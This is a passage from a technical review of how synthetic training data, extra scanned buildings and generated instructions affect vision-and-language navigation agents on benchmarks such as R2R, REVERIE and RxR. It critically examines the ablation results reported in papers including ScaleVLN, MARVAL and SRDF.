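| 200 | 700,000 | 74.8% | 64.6% | 82.7% |
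| 400 | 700,000 | 75.2% | 65.3% | 83.0% |
| 800 | 700,000 | 76.3% | 66.0% | 83.4% |
| 800 | 1.4 million | 76.0% | 66.6% | 80.7% |
| 800 | 2.89 million | 76.6% | 67.7% | 79.2% |

Going from 200 to 800 buildings raised SR by 1.4 points when the number of routes was fixed at 700,000, while quadrupling the routes in a fixed set of 800 buildings raised it by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of buildings matters more than the number of samples.

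The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. SR fell slightly when the routes doubled to 1.4 million, so differences of a few tenths of a point are probably noise, including the 0.4-point difference between 200 and 400 buildings. SPL, which penalises detours, rose more with four times the routes (1.7 points) than with four times the buildings (1.4 points). If every agent had the same 5.1 million pretraining examples, it could see each route about seven times in the set of 700,000 but fewer than twice in the set of 2.89 million, so longer training might have improved the results from the larger set.

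All six agents had also trained on PREVALENT, an older set of 178,270 synthetic examples in R2R's own buildings, so the row with no added buildings already includes a large gain from synthetic data. Without any synthetic data, SR was 65.3%. PREVALENT alone raised it to 72.9%, and the HM3D data alone, a set 16 times larger, raised it to 75.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from a modest number of additional instructions for familiar buildings, and new buildings added a few more points.

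Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage from using more buildings on REVERIE. With 51,018 instructions in each case, their agent did better when the instructions came from all 900 buildings than when they came from 200. It also did better with 900 buildings than with 400 at a larger fixed number of instructions. SR was still rising slowly at 900 buildings. *NavOL* (2026) reports that a navigation policy achieved higher SR and SPL when it trained in ten scenes instead of one.

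Adding scenes probably helps only above some minimum number of routes. *WoMAP* (2025), on the related task of finding an object with a robot, reports that adding scenes reduced success when there were only 100 or 200 training trajectories in total, and raised it when there were 500. With very few examples per scene, the model may not learn any scene well enough to generalize from it. Chen and colleagues' 900-building set had about 57 instructions per building, which was evidently enough.

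According to the theory in the previous section, drawing more routes in the same way from the same buildings should not make the instruction more necessary. The small gain in SR is consistent with this but does not test it. Wang and colleagues' table separates the effect of buildings from that of routes, which few later experiments do. But it omits the no-instruction score, so it cannot show how much of the 1.4-point gain from more buildings comes from better use of the instruction.

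### Impassable links and broken images

The quality of the graph had a larger effect than the number of buildings. Wang and colleagues generated R2R-style data for the same 800 buildings, once with their own graphs and once with AutoVLN's, without repairing the images in either set. In AutoVLN's graphs, 29% of the links pass through obstacles, and there are about a third as many viewpoints per square metre as in the new graphs. An agent trained on the AutoVLN version reached 72.8% SR in unseen buildings, no better than without the new buildings. With the new graphs, SR was 76.0%.

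Wang and colleagues blame the impassable links, which produce routes that could not occur on R2R. This seems likely, but the sparser graphs also yield fewer and different routes, and the experiment does not separate these effects. In seen buildings, the agent with AutoVLN's graphs did better instead, succeeding in 84.4% of episodes compared with 79.8% with the new graphs.

The same faulty graphs had worked well on REVERIE, where AutoVLN raised SR from 44.4% to 55.9%. One possible explanation is that a link through a wall harms training much more when the instruction describes each turn. If the instruction is "turn right" where a wardrobe blocks the way, the agent learns to associate the words with the wrong action. A REVERIE-style instruction does not mention the turn, so the agent can still learn something from the rooms at either end.

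Repairing the images raised the success rate (SR) for HM3D from 76.0% to 76.6%. Repair mattered more for Gibson, which has worse scans. Adding Gibson's buildings with unrepaired images lowered SR slightly, to 76.3%, even though it increased the number of new buildings by 61%. Adding them with repaired images raised SR to 78.1%. The number of buildings is therefore a poor measure of a dataset's visual variety.

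### The gap between seen and unseen buildings

Agents had always done better in buildings they had trained in, and one of the main aims of adding data was to close that gap. Pretraining on new buildings did not close it. Wang and colleagues got their best result by also keeping the HM3D routes in the training data during fine-tuning, which raised SR in unseen buildings from 76.6% to 79.1%, less than a point below the same agent's 80.0% in seen buildings. Adding PREVALENT, which has extra routes in R2R's own buildings, lowered unseen SR from 76.6% to 75.8% on its own and from 79.1% to 77.1% when combined with the HM3D routes. Wang and colleagues suggest that PREVALENT made the agent overfit those 61 buildings.

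With a larger image encoder and altered training images, the final agent reached 80% on R2R's test set, compared with 73% for the previous best agent and 86% for people. Human-written instructions were still important. An agent pretrained on all the data, including both building collections, reached only 57.0% in unseen buildings before fine-tuning, and about 21 points more after fine-tuning on R2R.

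Part of the gap between seen and unseen buildings closed because the agent did worse than it could have in seen buildings, where several other versions scored above 82%. The effect was larger for the simple agent from the original R2R paper. When Wang and colleagues trained it on R2R and ScaleVLN instead of R2R and PREVALENT, SR rose from 37.3% to 47.5% in unseen buildings and fell from 58.2% to 49.9% in seen ones.

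This is good evidence that new buildings make agents rely less on memorised details of particular houses, as supporters of scale expected. But we can't learn much from a small gap about the general habits in an exploration prior. Those habits work equally well in both groups of buildings, so an agent that guessed well everywhere would have no gap.

Kamath and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern on RxR, where MARVAL's additional data helped much more in seen buildings than in unseen ones. In seen buildings, MARVAL raised the best nDTW, which measures how closely the agent's path matches the described one, from 71.1 to 79.1. In the unseen test buildings, it raised nDTW only from 64.6 to 66.8 and SR from 60.4% to 60.7%. The comparison may understate what the new data contributed, because the previous best system combined three agents.

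Its pretraining ablations suggest a reason. The table gives SR for the smaller version of the agent before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining data | RxR, seen | RxR, unseen | R2R, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 22.3% | 23.2% | 33.5% |
| Plus 1 million Marky instructions in the training buildings | 64.8% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Plus 178,000 instructions from an older generator | 48.5% | 45.0% | 40.3% |
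| Plus 3.2 million Marky instructions in Gibson buildings | 61.4% | 55.6% | 52.5% |

Each row includes the data in the rows above it. The largest improvement, 27 points on unseen RxR buildings, came from adding a million instructions in the same 61 buildings. Kamath and colleagues report that the Gibson data added 11 points on RxR and 12 on R2R, but they measured this from the third row, where the older generator's poorer text had already lowered the scores. Compared with the second row, the gains are 5.4 and 2.5 points, and SR in seen buildings is 3.4 points lower. Some of the reported gain is probably recovery from the poorer instructions. The Gibson data also added both buildings and examples, so their effects cannot be separated.

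Varying the images also helped, but the gain overlapped with the gain from adding buildings. Using a generative model to re-render Matterport3D panoramas from positions up to 1.5 metres away raised SR on unseen RxR buildings by 6 points without Gibson, but by only 0.3 points with it. This fits the idea that new buildings help partly by showing the agent more views.

Kamath and colleagues also examined when the fine-tuned agent, MARVAL, made its first mistake in unseen RxR buildings. MARVAL completed more routes without any error than human followers did, but people reached the goal in 94.5% of episodes and MARVAL in 64.8%, because people recovered from their errors far more often. Recovering requires using the instruction to notice that the surroundings no longer match it. MARVAL might fail to notice the mismatch, or it might lack practice at retracing its steps, and the error counts alone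 do not distinguish these possibilities.

### Dialogues, objects and longer routes

If an agent trained on a larger dataset learns more than the patterns of one benchmark, it should also improve on others. Wang and colleagues tested their agent on CVDN, where the text is a dialogue between someone searching for a target and someone who knows the way. The score is how much closer the agent gets to the target. Their agent scored 6.97 metres, compared with 5.58 for the previous best system, although the synthetic instructions contained no dialogue. They explain the gain by arguing that a shortage of visual data is the main bottleneck in the field.

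Other results from the same paper support that explanation. Repairing the images helped, and a depth sensor added 1.2 points to R2R SR without the HM3D buildings but nothing with them. However, the previous best system on CVDN used a different agent, and there is no CVDN score for DUET without the new data, so some of the 1.39-metre gain may come from the agent's design. If the explanation is right, much of the benefit of scale comes from training on more buildings rather than more instructions.

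REVERIE offers a way to check this, because an agent that reaches the right place still has to pick the right object there. Chen and colleagues reported both scores for unseen buildings. The last column here divides the second score by the first:

| Training data | Reached the place | Picked the right object | Right object, once there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 44.4% | 30.3% | 68% |
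| Plus synthetic ones in the same buildings | 47.0% | 32.2% | 68% |
| Human ones, after pretraining on 900 new buildings | 50.9% | 34.7% | 68% |
| The same, with the new buildings kept in fine-tuning | 55.9% | 36.6% | 65% |

All of the improvement in finding objects came from reaching the right place more often. Once there, the agent was no better at identifying the object in the instruction, and in the last row it was slightly worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining taught the agent to explore efficiently. They suspect that the generated instructions were too vague to help it identify objects, since the descriptions often fit more than one object, such as several pillows on a sofa. Objects may also have been harder to identify in the additional places the agent reached.

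ScaleVLN's version for REVERIE has 3.8 times as many examples and cleaner graphs. It raised navigation success again, to 57.0%, but the share of all episodes in which the agent identified the correct object fell to 35.8%, or 63% of the episodes in which it reached the right place. In this task at least, the extra data improved navigation but not the reading of object descriptions.

The experiment in Wang and colleagues' appendix that comes closest to testing route-following uses R4R, a dataset that joins pairs of R2R routes end to end, so its paths are often not the shortest. They fine-tuned a different agent, HAMT, on R4R, with and without ScaleVLN in its pretraining. ScaleVLN raised SR from 41.5% to 44.2%, nDTW from 51.2 to 52.8 and sDTW, which counts nDTW only for successes, from 30.0 to 32.7. Dividing sDTW by SR gives the average nDTW on successful episodes, which rose from 72 to 74.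 The agent therefore arrived more often and followed the described path slightly more closely.

This is a modest sign that the instruction played a larger part, since an agent that only guessed the goal would not know to take a detour. The rest of the appendix covers image encoders, starting weights, depth, other agents, leaderboard scores and object grounding. None of the experiments removes or alters an instruction. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026), a simulated dataset for robots, proposes such a control as part of its standard evaluation. It would give an agent a random or incorrect instruction to test whether the agent follows directions or just moves toward whatever looks like a goal. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* leaves the results for a later paper.

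### Learning where rooms are from house tours

Scanned buildings are limited in number, so some researchers have turned to video. Lin, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials for “Learning Vision-and-Language Navigation from YouTube Videos”*, used 4,078 house tours by estate agents. They kept one frame every two seconds and removed frames with people or outdoor scenes, which left 568,000 images. Each route is a sequence of four to seven frames in order. A vision-language model identifies the rooms and objects, another network predicts the turn between frames, and a program inserts both into sentence templates from R2R.

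They measured layout knowledge directly, though they did not vary the number of videos. Given a panorama and a type of room, an agent had to say which of twelve directions the room was in. An agent pretrained to judge whether the frames of a route were in a plausible order reached about 40% accuracy, while one without that task reached 10%, close to chance. The researchers credit this knowledge for their agent's success at tasks such as finding an office off a hallway. The knowledge is an exploration prior, and here it clearly came from training on routes.

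Video is hard to scale further because it does not record actions. *ImagiNav* (2026) notes that most methods need precise estimates of the camera's position to infer how it moved. *Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale* (2025) avoids this problem by using scanned buildings, where the agent produces its own demonstrations. The agent learns to search for places shown in pictures, and captions then turn the pictures into language goals. The method explicitly aims at exploration and produces 46 million trajectories.

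Navigation can improve with more training data even when there are no instructions. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to follow a series of photographs. Increasing the simulated training data from 1.2 million to 12 million samples raised its success rate in real buildings from 22% to 75% over 63 trials. This robot also practised recovering from its own mistakes, and a version that only copied expert routes did poorly even with 12 million samples. Suomela and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset gave the robot too little of this practice. Since the task involved no language, a similar improvement in an instruction-following agent is not evidence of grounding.

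### Twenty thousand scenes and continuous control

Most recent systems use R2R-CE, a version of R2R without a navigation graph. The agent moves forward 25 centimetres or turns 15 degrees per step, and it can bump into furniture. *Image2Sim* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest scaling curve on R2R-CE. Its system turns photographs and videos into interactive 3D scenes, using a generative network to fill in what the camera missed. It produced more than 10 million training samples from 19,936 scenes. A third of the samples contain step-by-step route instructions, while the rest give only an object or a need, and the agent has to find the way.

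The agent reached 46.1% SR in R2R-CE's unseen buildings when trained on human-written data alone. Adding generated data raised this to 56.9%, 63.8% and finally 66.3%. The paper describes the trend as log-linear and not yet saturated. The last increase in SR was the smallest, at 2.5 points, although SPL still rose by 5.6. The same agent with a wider camera view reached 70.3%, a larger gain than the last increase in data produced.

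The agent had never trained in the simulator used for the test, so simple memorisation of its images is unlikely to explain the results. But scenes, routes and instructions all increased together along the curve. Wang, Lee and colleagues present this as a strength of the method, and it may be one for building a good agent. It also makes the experiment less informative than the 2023 ablation, because the effects of the three can't be separated. On a real robot, the agent succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with route instructions, against 8 for the best earlier systems, and in 9 of 20 with goal instructions, against 5. The advantage was larger by one success with goal instructions, where the agent had to explore, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with 20 trials.

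*SimpleVLN* (2026) reports that adding ScaleVLN to the human-written demonstrations improved generalisation to unseen buildings. It then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward, on new tasks set in the R2R, RxR and ScaleVLN buildings. Each group of buildings improved the results, and the mixture worked best, reaching 70.1% on R2R-CE and 71.0% on the continuous version of RxR. The best published results on R2R-CE are therefore around 70%, up from 55% for the agent that Wang and colleagues trained on ScaleVLN in 2023.

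Agents can also reach such scores with much less data. *GroundingVLN* (2026) compares methods on R2R-CE by the size of their training data, and its own agent has the highest SR in the comparison with 188,000 examples. ABot-N0, which covers five kinds of navigation, uses 21.9 million. A GroundingVLN example is a single decision, while most of ABot-N0's are whole trajectories, so the difference is even larger when counted in trajectories, at 21,000 to 16.9 million. The two systems also differ in their design and in the tasks they have to learn, so this is not a controlled test of data size. But GroundingVLN's result shows that an agent can reach the top of this benchmark with little more than the human-written routes, if each training example ties a decision to something visible in the scene.

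## Experiments on the wording of generated instructions

Adding buildings and routes changes both what an agent sees and what it reads, so either could explain a higher success rate (SR). Training on two datasets with the same routes and images but different instructions avoids this problem. An agent that ignores language should do equally well with either dataset, so a difference in SR would be evidence that the agent learned something from the words.

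### How well people could follow early instructions

Two instruction generators produced much of the early synthetic data. One came from *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, and the other, EnvDrop, was a later version that trained with randomly deleted image features. Both were LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, asked 37 people to follow their output in the simulator, with three people trying each instruction. For comparison, they also tested a template program, new human instructions and human instructions with deliberate errors. These are the results on 340 routes in R2R's training buildings:

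| Instructions | SR of human followers |
|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower generator | 42.3% |
| Template program | 43.6% |
| EnvDrop generator | 47.7% |
| Human, with objects swapped | 51.3% |
| Human, with directions swapped | 58.9% |
| Human, with steps removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| Human, unaltered | 75.1% |

People did better with human-written instructions that had "left" and "right" mixed up than with instructions from either generator. In unseen buildings, the two generators' instructions led people to the goal in only 35.8% and 42.3% of attempts.

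Generated instructions usually sound normal, so their errors are easy to miss. *FOAM* (2022), which trained a generator on feedback from a navigation agent, gives an example. A person described a route that goes downstairs and outside, then through a door on the right into an outhouse. EnvDrop's instruction for the same route describes going down the stairs, turning right and following a hallway to a door, but doesn't mention going outside.

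ScaleVLN used EnvDrop's generator for all of its R2R-style pairs. These instructions contain only 172 different words, compared with 3,063 in R2R's 14,039 human-written training instructions. Such a small vocabulary limits how precisely an instruction can describe a landmark, and it probably lacks the words for specific ones such as moose antlers. This isn't necessarily a problem for grounding, since a correct "turn left" can be enough to identify the right exit.

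### Choosing landmarks before writing

Marky, the generator that Kamath and colleagues used for their 3.2 million Gibson instructions, came much closer to human quality. In *Less is More*, Wang, Montgomery and colleagues (2021) argued that earlier generators received too much visual information. An instruction mentions only a few of the objects in a panorama, so a generator given the whole panorama can learn spurious links between images and words.

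Their solution used the RxR dataset, whose instructors spoke while moving through a building and which records where they were looking as they said each word. The researchers extracted 971,000 landmark phrases, such as "white couch", and matched each one to a view using an image-text model and the timing of the speech. They trained a detector on these matches to pick about one landmark per panorama. A language model then writes an instruction from the selected landmarks and the turns between them.

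In a new study, people followed several kinds of instructions on R2R's unseen validation routes:

| Instructions | SR of human followers |
|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, trained on R2R | 42.0% |
| Speaker-Follower, trained on RxR | 57.8% |
| Marky, with only the view toward the next viewpoint | 64.9% |
| Marky, with detected landmarks | 70.8% |
| Human-written | 74.9% |

More than half of the improvement over the original Speaker-Follower came from training on RxR, which is larger and has much more detailed instructions. Landmark selection and a better language model added another 13 points. On RxR's longer routes, a large gap remained between Marky's instructions (61.5%) and human instructions (78.4%).

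Marky receives selected landmarks but not their surroundings, so it can write "Leave the room" for a room with several exits. This weakness matters especially for grounding, because the instruction is accurate but doesn't specify which exit to take, and the agent can only choose by habit.

Kamath and colleagues found that agents also benefited from the better text. When added to the human data alone, the older speaker's instructions raised SR before fine-tuning by only 2 points on unseen RxR buildings and 8 on R2R, while Marky's raised it by 27 and 17. Marky's set was also larger and had longer routes, so the wording can't account for the whole difference. Stronger evidence came from removing the older speaker's instructions from the largest training mixture, which raised SR by 1.1 points on RxR and 1.8 on R2R even though it left fewer routes to train on.

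### Two generators on the same new routes

In ScaleVLN, Wang and colleagues compared two instruction generators on the same HM3D routes. EnvDrop's LSTM was trained from scratch on R2R, while GPT-2 was pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text and produced more varied descriptions.

| Generator | BLEU-4 | Agent's SR, unseen | Agent's SPL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.4 | 75.8% | 66.1% |
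| EnvDrop's LSTM | 27.7 | 76.6% | 67.7% |

BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words an instruction shares with human references. Wang and colleagues conclude that both sets of instructions are low quality but that the text still strongly influences learning to navigate.

The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The 0.8-point difference in SR is not much larger than the apparent noise in their experiments on the number of routes, although the 1.7-point difference in SPL is somewhat more convincing. It's also unclear which generator was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found no correlation between a generator's BLEU score and how well people could follow its instructions. The experiment mainly shows that a more fluent and varied generator doesn't automatically produce better training data.

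### The Self-Refining Data Flywheel

Several of the ScaleVLN researchers then tried to improve the wording of the instructions. *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SRDF, a loop in which an instruction generator and a navigation agent filter and improve each other's training data. Wang and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

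The loop starts with R2R's human-written pairs and about 3.07 million routes without human descriptions, taken from ScaleVLN's HM3D data and PREVALENT. It then works as follows:

1. The generator trains on the human-written pairs. It is Mantis, a pretrained vision-language model that can take several images at once.
2. For each route, it writes several varied instructions for training the navigator. It also writes one instruction using its most probable word at each step, as a candidate for its own later training.
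3. The navigator, DUET, trains on the generated instructions and then fine-tunes on R2R.
4. The navigator tries to follow each generated instruction. A program compares its path with the route that the instruction is supposed to describe.
5. If nDTW is at least 0.9, the pair stays in the navigator's training data. If SPL is 1, a candidate instruction goes into the generator's training data.
6. The generator trains again with the selected candidates and rewrites the instructions that fell below 0.9. The navigator trains on the new mixture, and the loop returns to step 4.

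After three rounds, the dataset had 20.4 million instructions for the same routes, with six for each HM3D route and twelve for each PREVALENT route. Its vocabulary had grown to 10,363 words.

The generator receives images along the route with the turns written between them, such as "left (33.14 degree)". Without the written turns, its score on SPICE-D, a text measure that includes directions, fell from 28.4 to 24.4. The model evidently inferred turns poorly from images alone.

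An SPL of 1 doesn't guarantee a perfect match with the route, although Wang and colleagues describe it as one, because SPL doesn't penalise an agent for stopping early within 3 metres of the goal. If an HM3D route has six viewpoints 1.4 metres apart and the navigator stops two viewpoints early, it is 2.8 metres from the goal. The episode succeeds with an SPL of 1, but its nDTW is only about 0.79. The generator can therefore learn from an instruction that would fail the navigator's filter.

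### Twenty million instructions, three rounds

Wang and colleagues first trained agents on one existing dataset at a time, which gives an idea of how useful the older instructions were:

| Training data | Pairs | SR, unseen | SPL, unseen | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, human-written | 14,000 | 65.9% | 55.9% | 0.85 |
| PREVALENT | 1.0 million | 67.1% | 54.8% | 0.82 |
| ScaleVLN | 4.9 million | 63.9% | 50.1% | 0.78 |

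The agent trained on ScaleVLN's data had about 350 times as many pairs as the agent trained on human-written data, but did worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the instructions. The difference in images and graphs probably contributed too, because R2R's training buildings come from the same collection as its test buildings. PREVALENT also uses R2R's training buildings, and its million instructions produced a slightly higher SR than the human-written ones.

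The last column is the average path efficiency on successful episodes. By this measure, the agents trained only on synthetic text wandered more.

SRDF's own results, with a stronger image encoder, were much higher. The baseline in this table trained on PREVALENT and ScaleVLN's HM3D data with the same encoder:

| Navigator | Generator's SPICE score | SR, unseen | SPL, unseen | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
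| Baseline | 21.8 | 78.6% | 69.9% | 0.89 |
| Round 1 | 23.7 | 82.4% | 75.9% | 0.92 |
| Round 2 | 25.2 | 83.6% | 77.3% | 0.92 |
| Round 3 | 25.7 | 84.4% | 77.6% | 0.92 |

SPICE measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in an instruction match those in human references. The largest increase in SR, 3.8 points, came from replacing EnvDrop's generator with Mantis and writing more instructions per route in round 1, before any filtering. Filtering and rewriting added another 2 points over the next two rounds. Round 3 started from the weights of round 2, so some of its 0.8-point gain may be due to longer training.

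The ratio of SPL to SR rose from 0.89 to 0.92, so detours on successful episodes shrank from roughly 12% of the shortest distance to 9%. DUET can go back to places on its map, so it can succeed by searching when it fails to interpret an instruction. The shorter detours suggest that it searched less. Better use of the instruction would explain this, but so would better predictions of where rooms are. The ratio also didn't improve after round 1, although the instructions did.

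The final SRDF system, with further additions during fine-tuning, reached 85% SR and 78% SPL on R2R's test set, compared with 86% and 76% for people. The survey by Wang, Sheng and colleagues credits this near-human result to data augmentation, though the buildings and routes were already in ScaleVLN and PREVALENT. SRDF reached slightly fewer goals than people did, but its SPL was higher because it took shorter paths when it succeeded, with the advantage of full panoramas.

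### The same Matterport routes with old and new wording

The clearest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Wang and colleagues kept PREVALENT's routes and replaced the instructions. One group of agents trained with PREVALENT's original text and the other with text from SRDF's second-round generator. The researchers also varied the number of instructions per route:

| Instructions per route | SR, old wording | SR, new wording | SPL, old wording | SPL, new wording |
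|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.9% | 73.9% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 75.2% | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| 6 | 72.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% |
| 12 | – | 77.1% | – | 66.5% |

The new wording was better in every comparison, and its advantage in SR grew from 2.0 points with one instruction per route to 4.1 points with six. R2R's unseen validation set has 2,349 instructions, so each SR has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The 2.0-point difference alone could be due to chance, but the 4.1-point difference is more than three standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

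This is strong evidence that agents do not ignore the text completely. It also fits the theory about noisy instructions. At the example junction with four equally common exits, raising the generator's accuracy from 70% to 90% would roughly double the information in an instruction, from 0.64 to 1.37 bits. When the old text was wrong, additional versions mostly repeated the error, which may be why results with the old text hardly improved after three instructions per route.

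The new text may also have helped through the missing-word task in DUET's pretraining. In ScaleVLN, adding this task to action prediction raised SR from 74.2% to 76.6%. More accurate text would help the agent learn from this task what a "banister" or an "archway" looks like, which could help it follow instructions and recognise rooms.

The experiment also weakens the evidence about wandering. With six instructions per route, SPL divided by SR was 0.87 for both the old and the new wording, so better text alone increased successes without making successful paths noticeably more direct. The rise from 0.89 to 0.92 in the main experiment may therefore have come from something else, such as more training or more instructions for the HM3D routes.

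Another comparison on shared routes had almost the opposite result. *AIGeN* (Rawal, Bigazzi and colleagues, 2024) generated new instructions for AutoVLN's HM3D routes, using GPT-2 trained to write text that a second network could not distinguish from human instructions. On unseen REVERIE buildings, SPL rose from 39.4% to 41.9%, but SR rose only from 54.0% to 54.4%. The average path length fell from 24.3 to 19.5 metres. REVERIE's instructions don't describe the route, so better text can't give an agent directions, but it may help the agent decide when to stop searching.

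After reaching the right place, the agent picked the right object about 65% of the time with the new text, compared with 64% before. SRDF's agent reached the right place more often, in 60.4% of episodes, but then picked the right object only 62% of the time. This comparison is less direct because its object-recognition component had to be trained from scratch. Neither result shows that better generated text helped the agent understand object descriptions.

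AIGeN also shows that vocabulary size is a poor measure of quality. Its instructions used 14,783 different words, about four times as many as REVERIE's human-written ones when counted the same way, but SR increased by only 0.4 points.

### Could the filter keep bad instructions?

SRDF's filter is based on the assumption that if the navigator reaches the end of a route by the right path, the instruction describes that path. But a navigator with a strong exploration prior could follow the route without using the instruction. For example, on the route from the bedroom to the kitchen, the generator might write "turn left at the piano" when there is no piano. If the navigator still takes the right path to the kitchen, the filter keeps the pair. Training on such pairs teaches the generator to mention landmarks that don't exist and reinforces the navigator's tendency to ignore them.

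The filter removes fewer errors when the navigator can guess the route despite a wrong instruction. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70 of 100 instructions are right and the navigator follows 90% of those correctly. If it also guesses the correct route for 40% of the wrong ones, the filter keeps 63 right instructions and 12 wrong ones, which reduces the share of wrong instructions from 30% to 16%. If it guesses correctly for 80% of them, the filter keeps 24 wrong ones, and the share falls only to 28%.

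The filter can also make the generator's training data less varied. It is most likely to pass wrong instructions on predictable routes and to reject good ones on unusual routes that are difficult for the navigator. The generator would then learn mainly from routes where instructions matter least. The navigator's data has less of this problem because SRDF rewrites failed instructions and keeps their routes.

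Wang and colleagues tested the filter on 783 routes in R2R's unseen validation buildings, for which human instructions exist. Their first-round generator wrote one instruction per route. They ranked these instructions by several methods, kept the top 400 each time and compared them with the human versions:

| Ranking method | SPICE | SPICE-D | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 783 instructions | 23.7 | 28.4 | 46.5 |
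| Image-text similarity (CLIP) | 24.4 | 28.7 | 45.8 |
| Mantis's own rating | 23.6 | 28.2 | 48.3 |
| Navigator's nDTW | 25.4 | 30.6 | 53.9 |

CIDEr gives more weight to matching rare phrases. The navigator's ranking did best on all three measures, including the one that covers directions. If the navigator had ignored the text and the routes were equally easy to describe, its top 400 should have matched the human instructions no better than the full set. Training on instructions selected by the navigator also raised the generator's SPICE score from 23.7 to 25.2, while training on CLIP's selection raised it only to 23.9.

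The remaining problem is that the 400 instructions belong to different routes from the other 383. A short, simple route may be easy to guess and to describe in the words a person would use. A navigator that didn't use the text could therefore still select instructions with above-average scores. A better test would rank several instructions for the same route, or check how many instructions still pass after researchers swap them between routes.

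The size of the final dataset puts a rough limit on how often the navigator could guess a route despite a wrong instruction. The dataset includes about 0.9 million candidate instructions that passed with an SPL of 1. If the generator wrote one candidate for each of the 3.07 million routes, as the algorithm specifies, about 30% passed. Correct instructions presumably pass at least as often as wrong ones, so at most about 30% of the wrong ones passed. This rules out a navigator that reproduces most routes regardless of the text, but it doesn't show how many of the instructions that passed were wrong.

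Studies with people give more reason for caution, because they show that an agent's performance can fail to reveal faults in instructions that matter a lot to people. Zhao and colleagues compared human success with the scores of three trained agents on the same instructions. The rank correlation for individual instructions was only about 0.22, so if there were no ties, the agents would pick the better of two instructions about 61% of the time. The agents were also unreliable at ranking whole generators. These agents were much weaker than SRDF's, but Wang, Montgomery and colleagues found a similar problem with a better agent. On RxR, it reached 55.7% SR with Marky's instructions and 56.5% with human ones, while people had done 17 points better with the human ones.

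Instructions can also be filtered without a navigator. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to score how well an instruction matches a complete route, using mismatched pairs and human instructions with deliberate errors as negative examples. The model never chooses actions, so a lucky guess about the route can't raise an instruction's score. They used it to rank 170,000 Speaker-Follower pairs. Agents trained on the top-ranked pairs consistently did better than agents trained on random samples of the same size. The training sets differed in their routes as well as their text, but the result suggests that the benefit of filtering doesn't depend on SRDF's circular design.

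### Instructions from large language models

General-purpose language models can now write instructions without training on navigation data, or rewrite human-written ones. *NavComposer* (2025), for instance, identifies the actions, scenes and objects in a video separately and combines them into an instruction. It needs no additional training for a new set of videos.

Measured error rates are scarce and hard to compare. *Semantic Map-based Generation of Navigation Instructions* (2024) examined 15 instructions from each version of a generator that works from labelled maps. The versions without panoramas or additional prompting made errors in every example, mostly by inventing details or confusing left with right. *LLM-Guided Indoor Navigation with Multimodal Map Understanding* (2025), which tested directions for people rather than training data for agents, counted 49.5% of a language model's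 responses as incorrect. About a sixth of these had only minor faults, such as two shops in the wrong order, so around 42% of all responses had more serious errors. Human judges rated about 30% of CAST's counterfactual labels as inaccurate.

Human checking produces better results, but an average rating can hide important mistakes. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), people verified the generated instructions, and evaluators then rated 640 of them from 1 to 6 on five qualities, including fluency and correct directions. The mean rating was 5.2. An instruction that scored 6 on four qualities and 2 on directions would also average 5.2, but it could send an agent the wrong way.

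Rewriting a human instruction avoids some of these errors because the original is usually right. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) describes a large navigation model whose training data includes three paraphrases of each instruction, which add variety but no information about where to turn. In *Unseen From Seen*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) also generate new views with different objects and layouts, and use a language model to revise the instruction to match. The new pairs can teach an agent that a different object calls for a different word, if both the image and the revision are correct. Their training includes a step to limit the effect of noise in the new data.

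*ETP-R1* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison for agent training because it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write new instructions for PREVALENT's routes. Gemini received the views along each route, with a red arrow pointing to the next viewpoint. It described the route in one, two or three parts, which gave six versions with different amounts of detail. The average instruction length rose from 31 to 48 words. Ye and colleagues report fewer invented details, but support this with examples rather than an error count.

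Replacing PREVALENT's text with Gemini's raised the sum of SR and SPL on R2R-CE by about 3 points, or roughly 1.5 points each. In pretraining, the agent became better at predicting actions and worse at filling in missing words. This could be because Gemini's text matched the routes better but sounded less like R2R's instructions.

Using both sets of instructions together raised the sum by another 6.6 points, twice as much as replacing the old text had. The routes were almost identical, so the older instructions were still useful despite their errors. Kamath and colleagues found the opposite when they added older instructions to Marky's. Style may explain the difference, because PREVALENT's generator learned from R2R, whereas Ye and colleagues deliberately gave Gemini no R2R examples. An agent following R2R's instructions may need both accurate descriptions and practice with R2R's writing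 style.

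## Tests that remove or alter the instruction

Agents trained on better-worded instructions performed better, so they learn something from the text. This doesn't show how much a trained agent depends on its instruction. Researchers have tested that since 2018 by removing or altering the instruction, mostly with agents that predate the largest datasets.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is to train a second agent without instructions. Its success rate (SR) shows how often an agent can succeed through habits alone. It doesn't show how the agent trained with instructions behaves, because that agent could have learned the same habits and still follow the instructions when they conflict with those habits.

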